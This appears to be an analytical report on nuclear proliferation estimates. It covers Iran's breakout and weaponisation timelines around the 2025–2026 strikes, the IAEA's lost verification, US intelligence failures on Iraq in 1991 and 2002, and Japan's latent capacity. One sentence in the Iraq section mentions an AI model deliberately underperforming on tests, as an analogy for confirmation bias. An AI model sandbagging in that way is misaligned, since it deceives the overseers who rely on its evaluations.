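Before the June 2025 strikes, published estimates of the time Iran would need for weaponisation ranged from a few months to two years, according to Iran Watch. As with the estimates for Japan, much of that range comes from different assumptions about what the state would build. Albright and Burkhard thought in 2022 that Iran could test a device underground or deploy a crude weapon within six months, but would need a year or two to put nuclear weapons on ballistic missiles.

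Estimates also depend on how much of the old work is still useful. Iran could pick up the project where it stopped if it kept its experts together and its designs were sound, but it would have to redo much of the work if the team dispersed or the tests before 2003 left serious problems unsolved. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, written just before the strikes, also treated the earlier work as likely to speed Iran up. Albright's institute favours heavy pressure on Iran and the Arms Control Association favours negotiation, so this point at least doesn't depend on which policy an analyst prefers.

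Iran could make a weapon's non-nuclear parts while it was still enriching uranium, in small laboratories that outsiders would struggle to find. If it did, the time left after enrichment might be short. An analyst who adds the time needed to build the weapon to the time needed for enrichment assumes that Iran would finish enriching before it started on the other parts.

### The American estimates before and after the strikes

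Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. Before the strikes, American intelligence estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb and build it in about three to six months. Afterwards the estimate rose to between nine months and a year. It was unchanged in May 2026, after a second round of American and Israeli attacks that began on 28 February and ended with a truce in early April. These estimates come from three unnamed sources cited in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year*, and the Director of National Intelligence's office did not comment.

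The figures sound comparable to the earlier breakout times, but they cover more:

| Estimate | Time | What Iran would have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Albright and Burkhard, June 2022 | Zero | 60 per cent uranium for one nuclear explosive |
| Albright and Burkhard, June 2022 | Within 6 months | A crude weapon or an underground test |
| Albright and Burkhard, June 2022 | 1–2 years | Nuclear weapons on ballistic missiles |
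| Wisconsin Project, June 2025 | About a week | Weapons-grade uranium for five weapons |
| American intelligence, before the June 2025 strikes | 3–6 months | A bomb |
| American intelligence, after the strikes and in May 2026 | 9–12 months | A bomb |

The sources did not describe the bomb. It was probably crude, since three to six months would be very short for a missile warhead.

They also did not break down the time, but the enrichment figures suggest how it was divided before the strikes. The Wisconsin Project estimates that Natanz and Fordow could together do about 130 SWU a day, and that enriching 60 per cent uranium further to produce enough for one weapon would take 96 SWU. In theory, that is less than a day's work. Even if preparing the plants had taken a few weeks, weaponisation must have accounted for most of the three to six months.

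It is harder to say why Iran would need extra months to build a bomb after the strikes. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also damaged the facilities at Isfahan that Iran had used, or planned to use, to turn uranium gas into metal, and Israel killed several senior nuclear scientists. Each of these could delay a bomb. David Albright told Ynet that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed", and thought the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended.

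The strikes lengthened the time Iran would need to build a weapon, and by that measure moved it back from Levite and Dalton's threshold stage to hedging. But Iran's leaders may want a bomb more after being attacked twice.

The 2026 attacks had little effect on the estimate because they concentrated on conventional forces. Israel hit some nuclear targets, including a uranium-processing facility. But Eric Brewer, who used to lead American intelligence assessments of the programme, said that Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew, probably in places too deep for American bombs to reach. Some officials thought the war had helped in a way the estimate doesn't measure. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the loss of its air defences would make it harder for Iran to protect a rush to a bomb.

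Iran's estimated time to a weapon was nine months to a year in the summer of 2025, and it was the same ten months later. The estimate measures how long Iran would need after deciding to build, so it doesn't shrink while Iran has not decided. If the agencies had believed that Iran started work in July 2025, they would have expected it to be nearly finished by May. The unchanged estimate therefore implies that they did not think Iran was rushing to build a weapon, although Ynet reports that individual agencies sometimes reach outlying conclusions.

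Any estimate made since the strikes also depends on what survived. Iran Watch thinks Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in less than a month if it had most of its material, some of its centrifuges and a finished secret plant, but that this could take several years if Iran could recover little or nothing. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60 per cent probably survived the June 2025 strikes. Even if Iran lost half of it, the rest would be enough for six weapons by Iran Watch's count.

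### What inspectors last knew

The figure of 440.9 kg of 60 per cent uranium describes a single day, 13 June 2025. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), its report of 4 June 2026, gives Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride on that date, by weight of uranium:

| Enrichment | Estimated stock, 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 kg |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 kg |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 kg |
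| Up to 60% | 440.9 kg |

Iran had another 834.4 kg of enriched uranium in other forms. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material, and the IAEA calculated the remaining 8 kg from Iran's information and from how the plants had run. The estimate for 17 May had been 408.6 kg. On these figures, Iran was adding nearly one weapon's worth a month, by Iran Watch's measure, when the attacks began.

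The estimate was good when the IAEA made it, but news reports still repeat it in the present tense. WDEF, for example, wrote in *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* that "Iran maintains a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms". The IAEA says it can't provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

Inspectors have lost continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared nuclear material is and how much there is. They build this record by measuring the material, sealing or filming it, and returning regularly to check that nothing has changed. They should normally check highly enriched uranium every month. Before the attacks, the IAEA was inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily. It stopped when the bombing began, and by the end of June had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July 2025, Iran's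 president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume, but Iran terminated it in November.

Inspectors can't simply resume a record like this where it stopped. If they returned and found 400 kg, they would have to work out whether the bombing had destroyed or buried the other 41 kg, which is close to one SQ, or someone had taken it away.

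Inspectors lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in February 2021, so the record of its centrifuges has been incomplete for much longer than the record of its uranium. Since June 2025, nobody outside Iran has had a verified figure for its uranium stock or its number of working centrifuges, the two main inputs to breakout time.

Inspectors have also never seen the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but a senior diplomat said its whereabouts remained unknown. The IAEA doesn't know whether the plant contains nuclear material. In February 2026 Iran said only that the plant had been "subjected to" military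 attacks.

The same tunnels held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent before the strikes, and the IAEA believes that about half of the 60 per cent stock was there. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite images and asked to inspect, but Iran refused. It's impossible to tell from the images alone whether Iran was removing the uranium, protecting it from another attack, or doing something unrelated.

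In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, but added that "nothing replaces access" (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*, 2026). The monitoring is useful evidence that Iran is not restoring Natanz, but much weaker evidence that it has no small enrichment plant inside a mountain. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent makes such a plant practical.

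The IAEA has reported even less about weaponisation. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) criticises the June report for not discussing the weapons-related sites that Israel and the United States bombed. The institute wants the IAEA's Board of Governors to require such reporting. But the IAEA's standing mandate covers nuclear material, so governments mostly have to rely on intelligence agencies for information about weaponisation, the stage that now determines their estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb.

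### What "not able to conclude" means

The IAEA sent its members another confidential report on 13 November 2026. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) quotes Grossi as writing that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". He also wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge over the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier.

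Grossi's double negative is deliberate. Inspectors could in principle report that nothing was diverted, that something was, or that they cannot tell, and his sentence rules out only the first of these reports. It would be equally true whether all 440.9 kg lay untouched in the tunnels or half of it had gone to a secret plant.

The phrase also has a legal history. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement allows the Board to report Iran to the Security Council if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It does not require proof of diversion, presumably because a state that had diverted material would be unlikely to provide it. The Board made a finding in those words on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. The finding concerned Iran's failure to explain possible undeclared material and activities at several other places, not the 60 per cent uranium, which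 inspectors could still visit.

Two different problems are now described in almost the same words. The older one concerns material that Iran may never have declared, and the newer one concerns declared material that inspectors can no longer count. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors based the resolution on the June 2025 finding that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement. A reader who knew only that the Board had referred Iran while 440 kg of uranium was missing from the record could wrongly infer that the Board had found a diversion.

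Western governments hold Iran responsible for the missing assurance. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason kept inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*). Their statement quoted the IAEA accurately and did not allege that Iran had diverted anything, but it put the quotation beside a long list of violations, which makes the IAEA's wording sound closer to an accusation.

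Iran, Russia and China read the same sentence as describing a consequence of the attacks. In a joint statement the day before, they said that inspections could fully resume only after the hostilities and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against further attacks, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026). Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection* quotes a blunter statement from Iran's mission in Vienna that normal safeguards "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances".

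The two sides mostly agree on the facts, including that inspectors have not seen the uranium since the attacks began. They disagree about whose fault that is and who should move first. The Western governments have the better legal case, because the IAEA holds that a state can never suspend its safeguards agreement. But Iran has a real practical grievance, since military action has twice followed IAEA findings.

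Given that grievance, Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is only weak evidence of diversion. A government would keep inspectors out if it had moved its uranium to a secret plant, but also if it had left the uranium in place and feared that an inspection report would help somebody bomb it. The refusal would be stronger evidence if Iran received credible guarantees against attack and still kept the inspectors out.

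Grossi has proposed that Iran take "gradual measures" towards normal inspections, but Iran has ruled out regular monitoring for now. Iran still admits inspectors to the power station at Bushehr, and its allies cite this as proof of good faith. Those visits don't help verify the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which was never stored there.

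## Iraq, 1991 and 2002: a programme missed and a programme imagined

When inspectors cannot see a programme, as in Iran since June 2025, analysts have to decide what the missing evidence means. American intelligence agencies got this wrong twice in Iraq, in opposite directions. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential commission's report of 2005, covers both estimates:

| | November 1990 | October 2002 |
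|---|---|---|
| What the agencies judged | Iraq would probably have no weapon until the late 1990s | Iraq was rebuilding its programme and could have a weapon by the end of the decade |
| Main reason | They had detected no formal, coordinated weapons programme | Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes |
| How they read the thin evidence | There was little to find | Iraq was good at hiding things |
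| What Iraq was doing | Secretly trying several ways to enrich uranium | No nuclear weapons work since 1991 |

### What inspectors found in 1991

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq twice a year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what they saw at the Tuwaitha research centre: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site.

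Under the safeguards of that time, inspectors measured the material a state had declared and checked that it was still there. Iraq ran its secret programme mostly with other uranium in other buildings (as Iran later planned to do at Fordow), so inspectors could account for all the declared material and still miss the programme.

After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to make a full declaration and authorised the IAEA to search for anything undeclared. In April 1991 Iraq replied that it had no weapons-usable material, although the IAEA already had highly enriched reactor fuel there under safeguards. The first inspection team arrived in May and located most of the safeguarded material, including some that the Iraqis had buried in farmland during the bombing. Someone had removed the equipment from the suspect buildings and had apparently damaged them further after the air raids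 to hide the traces. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a far bigger electricity supply than such a factory would need.

Soon after the first inspection team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These were magnets for electromagnetic separation, a method of enriching uranium that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. In June the Iraqis refused to let the second team into a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving by the back gate, and sent colleagues after it, who caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles loaded with the enrichment equipment.

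On 7 July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported. In September inspectors seized papers in Baghdad that documented a large, well-funded project to design a weapon.

The first team was looking for a centrifuge programme because governments' intelligence had suggested one. A watch list of centrifuge parts would not have helped anyone find Iraq's electromagnetic programme. Thorne argues that modern computers and magnets could improve the electromagnetic method for a state that didn't care much about cost, and he objects to commentators who called it obsolete.

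### How close Iraq was

The programme's size struck early visitors but was a poor measure of its progress. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports that its total value was initially estimated at $5 billion, and that later estimates were double that. It also cites David Kay, who led two of the inspections, for a figure of 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, puts the cost at roughly $1 billion and says that after nearly a decade Iraq had made only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched.

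Just after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a single bomb from the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors. The IAEA learned of this only in August 1995, when Iraq disclosed it after the defection of Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons industries. According to exportcontrols.info, inspectors concluded that Iraq could have finished an explosive design by the middle or end of 1991 if it had solved certain technical problems, but that a warhead for its missiles would have taken significantly longer.

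The claim that Iraq was months from a bomb in 1991 holds only for one crude device, made from foreign uranium, if everything went well. Hymans doubts even that, because the crash programme to build it had run into technical trouble and made almost no progress. He also argues that Saddam no longer expected his scientists to succeed when he invaded Kuwait. The crash programme is evidence against this second claim, since a leader who had given up on his scientists would hardly have asked them for a bomb within months.

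### How suspicion settled on the tubes

The discoveries of 1991 embarrassed the American intelligence agencies, and Iraq's continued deception of inspectors made the agencies more suspicious. In 1994 they agreed that the Iraqi government was "determined to covertly reconstitute" its programme but had not yet begun. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough fissile material for a weapon, but they could not tell whether that period had started. An estimate of how long a state needs after deciding to build a weapon gives little warning if nobody knows whether it has decided.

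By October 1997, the IAEA had no indication that Iraq could still make weapon-usable material in any practically significant amount, according to its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003). Inspectors left in 1998 after Saddam stopped them from working. At the end of 2000, American intelligence agencies still saw no major step towards reviving the programme.

Early in 2001, US intelligence agencies learned of an Iraqi plan to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes, The New York Times later reported. The CIA thought the tubes were for centrifuge rotors, the parts that spin. The United States told China that it was prepared to use force to stop a shipment, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). According to an extract in National Review, an Iraqi agent tried to get the seized tubes released by claiming that they would be made into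 race car parts in Lebanon. The lie was a fair reason for suspicion, but UN sanctions barred Iraq from buying the tubes for any purpose, so someone who wanted them for rockets also had a reason to lie.

The Department of Energy, which has the American government's main nuclear expertise, thought they were for rockets. So did the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had also dissented on North Korea in 1993. Both sides were looking at the same tubes:

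| Feature | Why the CIA and DIA suspected centrifuges | What they missed or discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | It suggested a nuclear use | Fourteen countries had made rockets from it, and Iraq had declared that it did so too |
| Dimensions | They resembled older centrifuge designs | They exactly matched Iraq's own 81 mm rocket |
| Precision | It seemed excessive for a rocket | It was lower than in Iraq's earlier centrifuges, and inexperienced engineers copying a design often ask for too much |
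| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube looked high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise one |

All the agencies agreed that the tubes could be turned into centrifuges. Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested the tubes and found that centrifuges made from them would work badly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such machines to make material for one weapon a year. The tubes it wanted were enough for 100,000 to 150,000 machines, which could have produced 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. If that uranium was 90 per cent enriched, each machine would have done about 0.3 SWU a year, less than half the output of Iran's IR-1. The Energy Department pointed out that no state seeking a bomb had ever run so many centrifuges.

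The CIA told policymakers that the agencies disagreed about what the tubes were for, but that everybody agreed they could be used to enrich uranium. Many analysts treated this agreement as evidence that Iraq had restarted its programme. But a possible use is only weak evidence of an intended one, especially for something that fits another use exactly.

Whether the tubes were for rockets was the easier question to settle. The CIA drew confidence from the US Army's experts on conventional weapons, who thought it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rocket motors. The two main rocket analysts among them later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's rocket, although the Energy Department had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but in September 2002 the agency rejected the idea because it had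 already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

When Iraq said it wanted the aluminium tubes for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges had become almost impossible to disprove, since analysts counted evidence against it as further proof of Iraqi deception. Someone who suspects an AI model of deliberately underperforming on tests could make the same mistake.

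### How the agencies voted

The agencies behind the October 2002 estimate disagreed more than their votes showed. Most judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. But the Energy Department, which voted with the majority, did not accept the majority's main evidence, the aluminium tubes. The department relied instead on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, the regrouping of former nuclear staff, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa.

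No other agency gave the uranium reports much weight. Those about Niger were based on forged documents, one of which gave the date "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The department's representative later conceded to the commission that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting", though he denied that anyone had applied pressure. A policymaker who counted how many agencies agreed would have seen near-unanimity, and might not have noticed that the people who knew most about centrifuges did not believe the claims about Iraqi ones.

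### What the later investigations found

Inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei presented the IAEA report *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* to the Security Council, covering 218 inspections at 141 sites. He reported no evidence of a revived weapons programme and said that the tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges. The IAEA had used Iraqi design papers and committee minutes to trace how engineers came to require more precision as they tried to copy the rocket.

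Ten days later the inspections stopped because war was about to begin. In April the IAEA reported that it had not had time to complete its assessment. But it had learned that fewer than a third of Iraq's former centrifuge staff still worked at the company that succeeded their group.

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme since 1991, and that its ability to do so had steadily decayed. The group thought rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, though not a perfect one. Just before the war, Iraq was accepting lower-quality domestic tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. The group attributed this mostly to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors. Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which were better suited to centrifuges,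 and was using them in its rocket work.

Two official inquiries blamed the agencies' analysis as well as their lack of information. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the information available before the war had indicated that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The WMD Commission agreed. It thought analysts had reason to suspect Iraq, given Saddam's record, but faulted them for coming to presume they were right and not telling policymakers how little evidence they had. It found no evidence of political pressure. There may have been no direct pressure, but the Energy Department's admission suggests that officials knew which answer would be awkward without being pressured.

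### What changed in method

The failure of 1991 led the IAEA to look beyond declared material. In 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their ordinary safeguards. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its workshops for centrifuge parts and its research on the fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is present. It must also describe every building on a nuclear site and let inspectors in at short notice, sometimes two hours. The inspectors may take environmental samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

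In Iraq, these rules would have given inspectors access to the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha. They would have helped less at Tarmiya, because inspectors would first have needed a reason to doubt that the site made transformers. The protocol is also voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in February 2021.

The IAEA also began to assess each state as a whole. Its analysts check whether a state's declarations are consistent with satellite images, trade records, published research and information from other governments. This makes it easier to notice something like an oversized power supply, but it requires more judgement than counting fuel rods. Russia and some other states objected that the approach left too much room for bias and for foreign intelligence. The American estimate of 2002 shows that the objection is reasonable. The US intelligence agencies had also looked at the whole country,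 and they interpreted each new fact to fit what they already believed about it, though the IAEA could check its own conclusions on the ground.

American reforms after 2003 dealt with how analysts reason and write. Congress passed an intelligence reform law in 2004 that created a Director of National Intelligence. Standards issued in 2007 require analysts to describe the quality of their sources, to separate evidence from assumptions and to consider other explanations. The estimate on Iran published later that year explained what it meant by "high confidence". Such rules would have exposed the weakness of the argument about the tubes, but they could not have supplied the evidence that analysts lacked in 1990.

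### Whether equipment shows capability

Lists of sensitive equipment are useful for choosing what to investigate. Between May 2002 and March 2003 the IAEA finished reviewing 9,965 communications about contracts to sell goods to Iraq. It found items from the nuclear section of the review list in 69 of them and prohibited items in nine. But a list of what a state has bought doesn't show whether its engineers can use the equipment.

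Libya is the clearest case of a country whose purchases alone would have suggested a far more advanced nuclear programme than it had. It bought a complete kit for an industrial-scale centrifuge plant from A. Q. Khan's network, along with blueprints for a nuclear explosive. According to Hymans, when IAEA inspectors came to remove the equipment after Muammar Qaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, they found much of it still in its packing crates.

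The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi have a general explanation for such failures. Building a weapon depends partly on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. A state can buy drawings and machines, but it has to train or hire people who know how to make them work, and it loses the skill if those people leave. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons by letting its communities of weapon designers disappear. Iraq lost much of its centrifuge skill this way in the 1990s, when its economy collapsed and many of its scientists took other jobs or left the country.

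Hymans puts more weight on management. In Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the evidence is a list of 17 dedicated weapons projects:

| | Started before 1970 | Started from 1970 on |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 7 | 10 |
| Succeeded | 7 | 3, with Iran undecided |
| Average time to success | About 7 years | About 17 years |

Later nuclear projects did not go faster than the first ones, which suggests that equipment and published science were not what mattered. Most of the later states had already run a research reactor for years before they decided to build a bomb, which the first three nuclear powers had not. Hymans blames the delays on leaders who overrule their scientists on technical questions or promote people for loyalty, which he says is easiest in states with weak institutions. China succeeded in nine years because General Nie Rongzhen, who liked to say "As a manager, I am a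 servant," protected his experts from Maoist politics.

The evidence for this is weaker than the averages suggest. The three later successes took five years in South Africa, 18 in Pakistan and 29 in North Korea, so the average describes none of them well. Hymans also dates North Korea's success to 2009 because he doesn't count its 2006 test. Some of the failures he counts had causes other than bad management. War ended the Iraqi project, and an Israeli air strike apparently ended the Syrian one.

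Management is also hard to use as a forecast. Few outsiders in 1960 could have known how well Nie was protecting his scientists, and by Hymans's own account, China's institutions should have led analysts to expect failure.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi and Libyan archives and interviewed participants, agrees in *Unclear Physics* (2016) that weak state capacity held back both countries' nuclear weapons programmes. But she thinks Iraq almost succeeded, while Libya never came close, and she questions how much control the leaders of such states have over their scientists. On her account, not all badly run states can be treated as harmless.

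The main reply to all these arguments is that a state can learn or buy what it doesn't know. Pakistan did both. Khan had worked for a European enrichment company and took its knowledge home, and by 1987 Pakistan was enriching uranium past 90 per cent. Iraq's crash programme tried to avoid the enrichment problem by using fuel it already had.

Hymans answers that poorly run projects also make bad purchases. Argentina's president Juan Perón hired an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, and announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion, when Richter had misread his own experiment. This argument gives good reason to expect delay but only weak reason to expect failure, since North Korea allows its scientists little independence and now has dozens of warheads. An equipment list is best used to estimate the least time a state would need if its people were competent, and many states will take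 much longer.

### Why correcting one error invites the other

In 2002, according to the National Intelligence Council, analysts feared "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". They had correctly learned from 1991 that Iraq could hide a large programme. But they then began to require proof that it was not hiding one, which Iraq could not easily supply. Froscher suspects that the same lesson made analysts more willing to believe that North Korea had a bomb.

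No single standard of proof would have given the correct answer about Iraq in both 1990 and 2002. Assuming that Iraq was hiding a programme until somebody showed otherwise would have been correct in 1990, but it misled the agencies in 2002. The State Department's bureau was right to find the evidence uncompelling in 2002, but a similar demand for positive evidence is roughly what went wrong in 1990. A stricter standard reduces false alarms but misses more real programmes. Governments therefore have to choose a standard partly by whether they would more regret failing to prevent a bomb or fighting a war over a programme that did not exist.

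Better evidence can reduce both the risk of missing a programme and the risk of imagining one. Comparing the tubes with the Italian rocket would have given even people suspicious of Saddam less reason to believe the tubes were for centrifuges. Inspectors with the right to go almost anywhere found the secret programme in 1991 and found no sign of one in 2003. But they only learned about the crash programme four years later, after a defection, and in 2003 they had less than four months to inspect.

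## Japan and South Korea: capacity without a decision to build

By 2002 Iraq had almost no nuclear capacity left, and American analysts inferred that it had a weapons programme partly from what they believed Saddam Hussein wanted. Japan has far more capacity than Iraq ever had, yet few analysts expect it to build a weapon soon. South Korea lacks Japan's enrichment and reprocessing plants, but many of its politicians openly say they want the country to be able to make a bomb. How close either country seems to a weapon depends on whether analysts consider what its government can do, what it wants, or both.

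### What Japan has

Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (Cabinet Office, 2026). About 9.9 tonnes were in Japan. Britain held 21.7 tonnes and France 12.8, which their plants had separated from Japanese spent fuel under contract. At 8 kg per significant quantity (SQ), the plutonium in Japan alone amounts to about 1,240 SQs. Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, the other states without nuclear weapons that publish figures under the same guidelines, have almost none.

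The number of SQs a country holds is an imperfect measure of how close it is to an arsenal. In 2025 the plutonium stock inside Japan grew by 1.3 tonnes, or 160 SQs, because reactor fuel arrived from France for the Takahama power station, but the delivery clearly did not bring Japan 160 bombs closer to an arsenal. The plutonium in the fuel is mixed with uranium, as is most of the rest of the domestic stock, and Japan would have to separate the two before making a weapon. The mixing is not much of a barrier, however, since the IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state could turn such mixtures into metal parts in one to three weeks.

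Japan separated no new plutonium in 2025. Its older reprocessing plant, at Tokai, has closed. A much larger one at Rokkasho, under construction since 1993, was still unfinished when Matsukubo reviewed the 2024 figures in *Reference Material*. At full capacity, the Rokkasho plant could separate about 7 to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. Rokkasho also has a centrifuge plant for reactor fuel, designed to provide hundreds of thousands of separative work units (SWU) a year, compared with the roughly 5,000 SWU needed for one bomb.

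For delivery, Japan has long experience with large solid-fuel space rockets, most recently the Epsilon, which first flew in 2013. Armed forces prefer solid-fuel missiles because they can be stored ready to fire. Unlike a satellite launcher, a missile must deliver a warhead that survives re-entry and lands near its target.

All of Japan's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards, and inspectors can track it closely. In 2025 the measured plutonium stock at the reprocessing plants was 3.2 kg below the recorded amount, a gap of less than 0.1 per cent. Small gaps like this arise from measurement error and from powder that sticks to equipment. In June 2026 the IAEA again drew its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Japan had remained in peaceful activities. It found no sign of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. The agency cannot draw a comparable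 conclusion about Iran. The conclusion about Japan covers only material and activities in one past year, so it doesn't address what a future government might decide.

### Why estimates for Japan run from months to years

Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons "within a matter of months", though they don't set out the steps. In 1977, Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated one year. An internal Japanese study, which the Sankei newspaper reported in 2006, estimated three to five years, but this was for a missile warhead, which explains part of the gap. The rest comes from assumptions that analysts rarely state when they give short estimates.

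An estimate that Japan could build a weapon within months depends on Japan using its existing plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium is usually at least 93 per cent plutonium-239. In Japan's domestic stock, the fissile isotopes, plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, make up only 67 per cent. Some experts have doubted that any state would build weapons from such reactor-grade material. But the US government disclosed in 1977 that it had tested a device made with it, and the Energy Department concluded in 1997 that even a state with simple designs could use it, with some loss of yield. The IAEA applies its 8 kg figure to this plutonium too. However, the Japanese study included a new reactor to produce purer plutonium, which suggests reluctance to rely on the existing stock.

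Short estimates also assume that design work would go quickly. Japan has excellent physicists, engineers and computers, but there is no public evidence that any of its scientists or engineers has ever built a nuclear weapon, so the argument about tacit knowledge applies to them as it did to the Iraqis. Japan also has no obvious place to test a weapon. It could field an untested one, but Hymans objects that few governments trust such weapons.

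Obeying the law would also take time. The Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes, and agreements with foreign suppliers restrict how Japan may use their material. Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires ninety days' notice. A government that waited out the notice before starting work would already have reached three months, Levite and Dalton's lower limit for a threshold state. Japanese governments since the 1950s have held that the constitution doesn't absolutely forbid nuclear weapons for self-defence, so it is less of an obstacle than outsiders often suppose.

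Public consent is the hardest part of a nuclear timeline to estimate. Hymans (2011), in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation*, argued that so many bodies can block a change in Japanese nuclear policy, including power companies and provincial governors, that a decision to build would be very difficult to carry out. Estimates usually start from a decision, so they leave out the time needed to win consent. Japan may be years from a weapon when a prime minister privately decides to build one, though months may be about right for a crude device once the whole country has agreed.

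### What the evidence says about Japanese intent

Japanese officials have considered nuclear weapons, and Levite and Dalton list Japan among the states that explored them. Between 1968 and 1970, a group of scholars wrote a two-part study for the cabinet's intelligence office, which Kase (2001) describes in *The Costs and Benefits of Japan's Nuclearization*. They found that Japan could make a small number of plutonium weapons but advised against it, because the weapons would alarm its neighbours, isolate Japan, and leave its crowded cities just as vulnerable as before. A 1969 Foreign Ministry planning paper went further, proposing that Japan not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being but always keep the economic and technical potential to produce them.

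Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced three non-nuclear principles in 1967: Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. A few politicians have since described Japan's civilian nuclear industry as a deterrent. In 2002 Ichiro Ozawa, then an opposition leader, said he had told a Chinese visitor that Japan could easily turn its plutonium into thousands of warheads. In 2011 Shigeru Ishiba, a former defence minister who became prime minister in 2024, said Japan should keep its power reactors because they would let it make a warhead fairly quickly.

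The 1969 paper is the best evidence of deliberate hedging, because it states an aim as well as a capability. But planning officials wrote it, and it doesn't show that any cabinet adopted the aim. Japan also had a civilian reason to want plutonium, because it has little fuel of its own and had been planning breeder reactors since the 1950s. Ozawa's and Ishiba's remarks show that some politicians valued the option once it existed, but they don't show that anyone built the plants to create it. A politician who hopes to deter China also has a reason to exaggerate in such remarks.

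Ford half-seriously hopes that Japan's plutonium makes China's leaders more cautious. He thinks that, in present circumstances, a latent Japan is better than one without the capacity or one with weapons. His evidence that latency deters anyone is President Biden's opposition to an Israeli strike on Iran's nuclear sites. Israel and the United States bombed those sites six months after Ford spoke, so any deterrence Iran had gained was not enough to protect it.

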